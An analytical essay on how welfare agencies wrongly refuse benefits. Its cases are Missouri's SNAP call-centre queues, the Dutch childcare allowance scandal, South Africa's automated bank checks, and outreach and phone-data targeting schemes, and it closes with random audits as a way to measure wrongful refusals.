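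American law requires welfare hearings to be independent. But independence helps much less if the person hearing the appeal has to use the same data as the agency, as in South Africa, or apply the same harsh rule, as in the Netherlands.

Jerry Mashaw, whose *Bureaucratic Justice* defended accurate administration as an ideal, objected more generally to relying on appeals. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) summarises his argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Accuracy, fairness and speed depend on how the whole system performs, so managers have to monitor them continuously instead of waiting for individuals to object.

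The point about measurement seems right, but it is not a reason to weaken appeals. Hanne got her money back by appealing, and no monthly statistic could have done that for her. An agency needs both appeals and monitoring, and should not use the number of successful appeals as its error rate.

### A telephone queue in Missouri

Applicants can be refused because they could not reach someone in time, even if no one made a wrong decision. Missouri requires SNAP applicants to complete an interview within 30 days, and most have to telephone a state call centre to do it. The lawsuit Holmes v. Knodell revealed that nearly half of the state's refusals were for not completing the interview. One plaintiff had called ten times in three days. The judge held that the state had violated applicants' right to due process, but could not simply order it to delete a faulty rule, because the refusals came from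 congestion at the call centre.

Daw and colleagues modelled the queue to find out what would fix it. The standard formula for staffing call centres, known as Erlang-A, assumes that callers who hang up never ring back. People who need money for food do ring back, so today's abandoned calls add to tomorrow's queue. The new model follows four groups:

- callers who are waiting or talking to an agent
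- callers who have hung up and will try again within hours
- callers who will try again days later, including those who have to send another document first
- people who now receive benefits and must call again at renewal, every six months

Some callers hang up and never try again, and the model counts them as procedural denials. Once an overloaded call centre has settled into a steady pattern, its equations reduce to

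people lost per day = new applicants + people due to renew − interviews successfully completed

If 600 people apply and 300 are due to renew each day, but agents complete only 700 interviews, the state loses 200 people a day for lack of an interview, regardless of how many are entitled to benefits.

Daw and colleagues fitted the model to daily reports that the state had disclosed in court, covering four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. At three of the four, callers abandoned more than half of all calls. One centre had about 52 staff for some 2,900 calls a day, and callers who got through had typically waited almost two hours. In the model, only about 620 of those calls came from new applicants, and the rest were repeat calls, follow-ups and renewals.

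Bringing the average wait at that centre below one minute takes 125 staff under the standard formula and 194 under the new model. At a centre with short queues, both give 58. An agency that uses the standard formula may therefore hire too few people where congestion is worst, and conclude that hiring doesn't help.

The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. By the model's estimate, it could reach that target without hiring anyone if it shortened calls by 75% or required renewal once a year instead of twice. With 50 more staff, halving the length of calls would be enough.

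These numbers are rough because the state's reports did not record who was ringing back. Daw and colleagues had to assume how soon and how often people redial, using court testimony and patterns in the daily totals. At the busiest centre, the model's estimates of how long successful callers waited were off by 27 minutes on average. The ranking of remedies is more reliable than the staff counts. Shortening calls by 75% looks unrealistic, since it would leave about five and a half minutes for an interview about a household's income, rent and members. Annual renewal seems more feasible, but changes in income would go unnoticed for longer, and the federal penalty would reflect the resulting payment errors but not the people who gave up on the telephone.

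### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, thousands of parents reached the authorities and many appealed, but they still lost. Working parents there can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on an estimate, and settles it after the end of the year. After a much-publicised fraud by organised gangs in 2013, politicians demanded stricter controls.

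From that year the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An employee manually checked the applications with the highest scores, so there was a human in the loop. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employee was not told why an application had scored high. The employee could still ask the parent for a great deal of paperwork.

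Parents also lost allowances through decisions that the model did not make. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies, and officials then stopped the allowances of parents who used them. In the best-known case, in 2014, officials did this to several hundred families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The officials made this choice themselves, and they treated a suspicion about the agency as a suspicion about every customer.

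The recovery of payments that followed did the most damage. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves and keep proof of payment. If they could not account for the full amount, the tax authority could demand the whole year's allowance back. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000 of it, and she can prove that she paid the provider €11,500. A proportionate rule would reduce her allowance to about €9,580, so she would repay €420. Under the strict rule, she would owe the full €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

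Parents who objected often waited a long time, and a parliamentary inquiry later found that the tax authority had not always given the courts complete files. The larger obstacle was how judges interpreted the law. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. Until then, a parent who understood the letter and brought her receipts to an independent judge could still owe the full amount because €500 was missing.

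An ordinary accuracy check would miss this kind of error. Under the rule in force, the mother's claim was incorrect, the flag was right and the authority had recovered €10,000. An auditor applying the same rule would have agreed. To notice the problem, somebody had to compare the size of the demand with that of the fault, or ask what had happened to the families. A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists did this over several years. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

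Redress has been slow and expensive. Parents could register until the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service. Parents recognised as victims get at least €30,000. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government said that after a full assessment about 60% had received the minimum and 40% had received more, with an overall average of about €40,400. The 40% must have averaged about €56,000. Payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which at the overall average suggests about 42,000 recognised victims.

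Nearly all the full assessments were finished by then, but some parents are still claiming for additional damage. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the finance ministry, also runs schemes for debts, for children and former partners, and for relatives of victims who have died. The cabinet aims to finish paying compensation to all parents by the end of 2027, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

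In mid-2026 the government had to answer questions about whether the flat minimum had overcompensated some parents, after a court ruling and reports in the newspaper NRC (the letter is published in Officiële Bekendmakingen). Some parents who lost a few hundred euros have presumably received €30,000. But assessing every loss first would have kept the worst-hit families waiting even longer, and the state had already made them prove everything once. Overpaying some parents seems the lesser error, though a lower minimum might have achieved much the same.

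### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month, about US$20, for adults who have less than R624 a month in "income" or "financial support". The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this by computer every month. If more than R624 has come into the applicant's bank account, SASSA refuses the grant, whatever the money was for.

Business Day reports a claim by Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, that 54% of the exclusions based on bank checks were wrong. The institute's factsheet gives the figure as 76%. Both sources refer to research by the institute, which campaigns for a universal basic income and has taken the government to court over this grant.

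In the main study, *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 people living in poverty who had gone without the grant in at least one of the three months from December 2023 to February 2024. They recruited most of them through Facebook and the rest through campaign groups and fieldwork. Based on people's own accounts of their income and circumstances, an average of 76% met the official criteria in a given month. Among those SASSA had rejected, 71% of the rejections cited income that the bank check had found.

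The source of the 54% is unclear. The study contains almost the same number, 53.85%, but that is the share of ineligible people approved by SASSA whose incomes were only slightly above the limit. The figure in the press may be a mix-up or may come from a separate calculation. *The pitfalls of poverty targeting* (Baduza, Howson and colleagues, 2025) applies the 76% to failed means tests, but it is also the share of all 900 respondents who qualified, including people who had never applied.

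Neither number is an error rate for the grant as a whole. The survey deliberately looked for people who had missed out, and it relied on what they said about their own money. They had nothing to gain from lying to researchers, but people who feel wronged are more likely to answer a survey about it. The better evidence is what the payments were. Respondents who seemed eligible but had failed the bank check described 230 of them:

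| Payment into the account | Number |
|---|---|
| One-off help, possibly from someone in the same household | 68 |
| Money for somebody else | 51 |
| Other one-off help | 41 |
| Pay for work | 31 |
| Gifts, loans, child grants, maintenance and the rest | 39 |

One woman's mother sewed clothes for church members, who paid into the daughter's account. Another applicant had borrowed money to buy food for Christmas. Neither payment seems to count as the applicant's income. The cases in the two rows for one-off help, nearly half of the total, are more debatable, because the rules also count "financial support" and do not specify whether that includes R700 from a sister for medicine. Some of these refusals may therefore be correct under the rules, although few people would defend such a rule.

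Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the Department of Social Development told the High Court that bank verification is among "the most effective and accurate mechanisms" available. The court ruled against the government, but the ruling has no effect while an appeal is pending. The hearing was due on 25 August 2026.

An appeal within the system offers little help because applicants may not submit new evidence, so in practice it repeats the same automated check. Of about 10 million appeals in the 2023/24 financial year, 98% failed. Checking the same bank statement again can only confirm the first result, so this failure rate does not support officials' claim that their checks worked. Of the 542 people in the survey who had appealed at least once, 32 had ever won.

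Money may be part of the explanation. Baduza and colleagues cite estimates that 17 to 18 million people qualify, while the budget covers about 8.5 million. An accurate check would approve far more people than the state has agreed to pay. So nobody in the finance ministry gains from finding out how often the check is wrong, though this does not prove that anyone wants it to be wrong.

People who never applied are even less visible to the agency. Of the 575 respondents who had not received the grant in any of the three months, a quarter had never applied, and about 70% of those would have qualified. Some did not know how to apply or had no device on which to fill in the form, which is available only online and only in English.

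### Reviews that nobody completes

Since 2025 SASSA has extended these checks to pensioners, disabled people and parents on other grants, partly because the Treasury made them a condition of its budget. The checks use bank and credit records to identify people who may have undeclared income. Those people must then bring documents to an office, so a human is involved only if the claimant can get there.

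In May 2025 SASSA put 210,000 people under review and gave them three months. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, it had capacity for 25,000 reviews a month, so staff could have seen at most 75,000 people before the deadline. Credit records also caused trouble for older people, because some contained incomes they had declared on loan applications years before they retired.

The totals since then are hard to reconcile. GroundUp's *Activists criticise social grant "savings"* reports roughly 292,000 reviews, 34,600 cancelled grants and 8,600 reduced ones. Daily Maverick gives almost the same figure, 291,581, but for people the checks had flagged by December 2025, not completed reviews. Later, GroundUp's *SASSA suspends 70,000 grant payments in crackdown* put the number of people flagged at about 495,000, of whom 70,000 had lost their payments for not complying.

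The finance minister described the nearly 35,000 terminations as grants that were "incorrect or fraudulent". Howson says that the vast majority of cancellations followed a review that the person had not completed. If she is right, nobody had established whether most of these people were entitled to their grants. Some will have stayed away because they knew they did not qualify. Others had no money for transport or never got the notice. The agency's figures cannot be used to tell these groups apart, and a similar problem arose with parents who did not reply in Britain's Child Benefit checks.

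SASSA says the process saves R44 million a month. That is about R630 for each of the 70,000 suspended grants, slightly more than a child support grant, so the saving may consist largely of money withheld from people who did not come.

A committee of the Parliament of South Africa defended the reviews, pointing out that a suspension is not a cancellation, that people get up to 90 days and several notices, and that staff had completed 240,000 reviews. These are real safeguards, and SASSA could test whether they are enough by sending fieldworkers to a few hundred of the 70,000 homes to find out who lives there and what they live on.

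### Systems that look for people left out

Some agencies use similar software to find people who should be getting more. Some Canadian pensioners on low incomes qualify for the Guaranteed Income Supplement but never claim it. The government has used machine learning to search staff's written notes for pensioners who probably qualified but were not receiving it. Staff then check the cases and contact the pensioners, who decide whether to apply.

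After a mother and her two daughters killed themselves in Seoul in 2014, leaving a last rent payment, the South Korean government began combining records of problems such as unpaid health insurance and disconnected electricity to find households in trouble. A model identifies households at high risk, and local officials telephone or visit to offer help. In 2022 another mother and her two daughters died in Suwon. Records had shown their unpaid insurance, but they did not live at their registered address, and the official who went there could not find them.

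A false alarm in either system usually leads only to a phone call or an unnecessary visit. Suppose that contacting a pensioner who turns out not to qualify costs €10 in staff time and annoyance, and that failing to contact one who does qualify costs her €1,500. By the same reasoning as for fraud checks, the agency should contact everyone whose chance of qualifying is above 10 ÷ 1,510, or about 0.7%. Finding one person who qualifies would justify contacting more than a hundred who don't. A model far too inaccurate to use for stopping payments could therefore be very useful for finding people who qualify.

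Outreach visits depend on the agency keeping outreach separate from fraud investigation. If officials pass outreach data to the fraud unit, people will see visits as a threat and avoid them. Visits also intrude, if only slightly, on people who want to be left alone.

Phone data raise a different problem, because they can decide who gets paid. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images to choose poor areas and mobile phone records to estimate which subscribers were poorest. People designed the model, collected survey data to train it and set the budget, but no caseworker visited each applicant. Bangladesh has been the site of a similar test, which compared phone records with a proxy means test, a method that estimates poverty from interviews about housing, schooling and possessions. Devpolicy gives the results:

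| | Poor people or households found by phone data | Found by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, rural programme | 47% | 33%, choosing by area |
| Bangladesh | 32% | 52%, proxy means test |

Selection by phone data missed 53% of the poor in Togo and 68% in Bangladesh. It did better than choosing whole areas in Togo, because that method is crude, and worse than interviews in Bangladesh, because researchers learned more from interviews than from call patterns. An agency with no time for interviews may reasonably choose the phone method, which is also cheaper. But about 15% of people in Togo lived in households without a phone, and no improvement to the model would have reached them.

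False alarms do more harm in such schemes than in Canada, because under a fixed budget each one uses up a payment that would have gone to a poorer person. They are still slightly less harmful than false alarms in fraud screening, since nobody loses money they were already relying on for rent.

### Sampling the refusals

The most direct way to find wrongful refusals is a random audit, in which the agency takes a random sample of refused claims and investigates each as if it were new.

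Suppose Hanne's agency refused 10,000 applications last year. It draws 400 and finds that 20 of those people were entitled, a rate of 5%. The simplest formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points either way. A method that is more reliable for small percentages, the Wilson interval, gives 3.3% to 7.6%, so the agency can say that between about 3% and 8% of its refusals were wrong. That means roughly 500 people, and probably between 330 and 760. If only 60 people had won appeals that year, most of the wrongly refused would have been invisible without the audit.

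At an hour per case, including a call to the applicant, 400 cases take only 400 hours, or a quarter of a person-year. The agency can also pay the 20 people what it owes them.

If the auditors look only at the original file, they will repeat the original mistake, as South Africa's appeals do. They need to ask the applicant, and sometimes an employer or a landlord. The result will also be unreliable if many applicants do not answer. If 100 of the 400 never answer and 15 of the other 300 were entitled, the rate among those reached is 5%, but the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 4% to 29%. Visiting a few dozen of the people who did not answer would narrow that range more than enlarging the sample would.

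An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one category. If 2,000 of 10,000 refusals were for missing documents, a simple random sample of 400 refusals would include only about 80 of them. The agency should sample extra cases from that group, then weight the results by the group's actual share of refusals. It should do the same for terminations and for automatic closures, which may not be counted as refusals in its statistics.

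A sample of the agency's files will not include people who never applied. To include them, the agency has to go outside its own records, using a household survey that covers both income and benefits and sending interviewers to visit people without phones.
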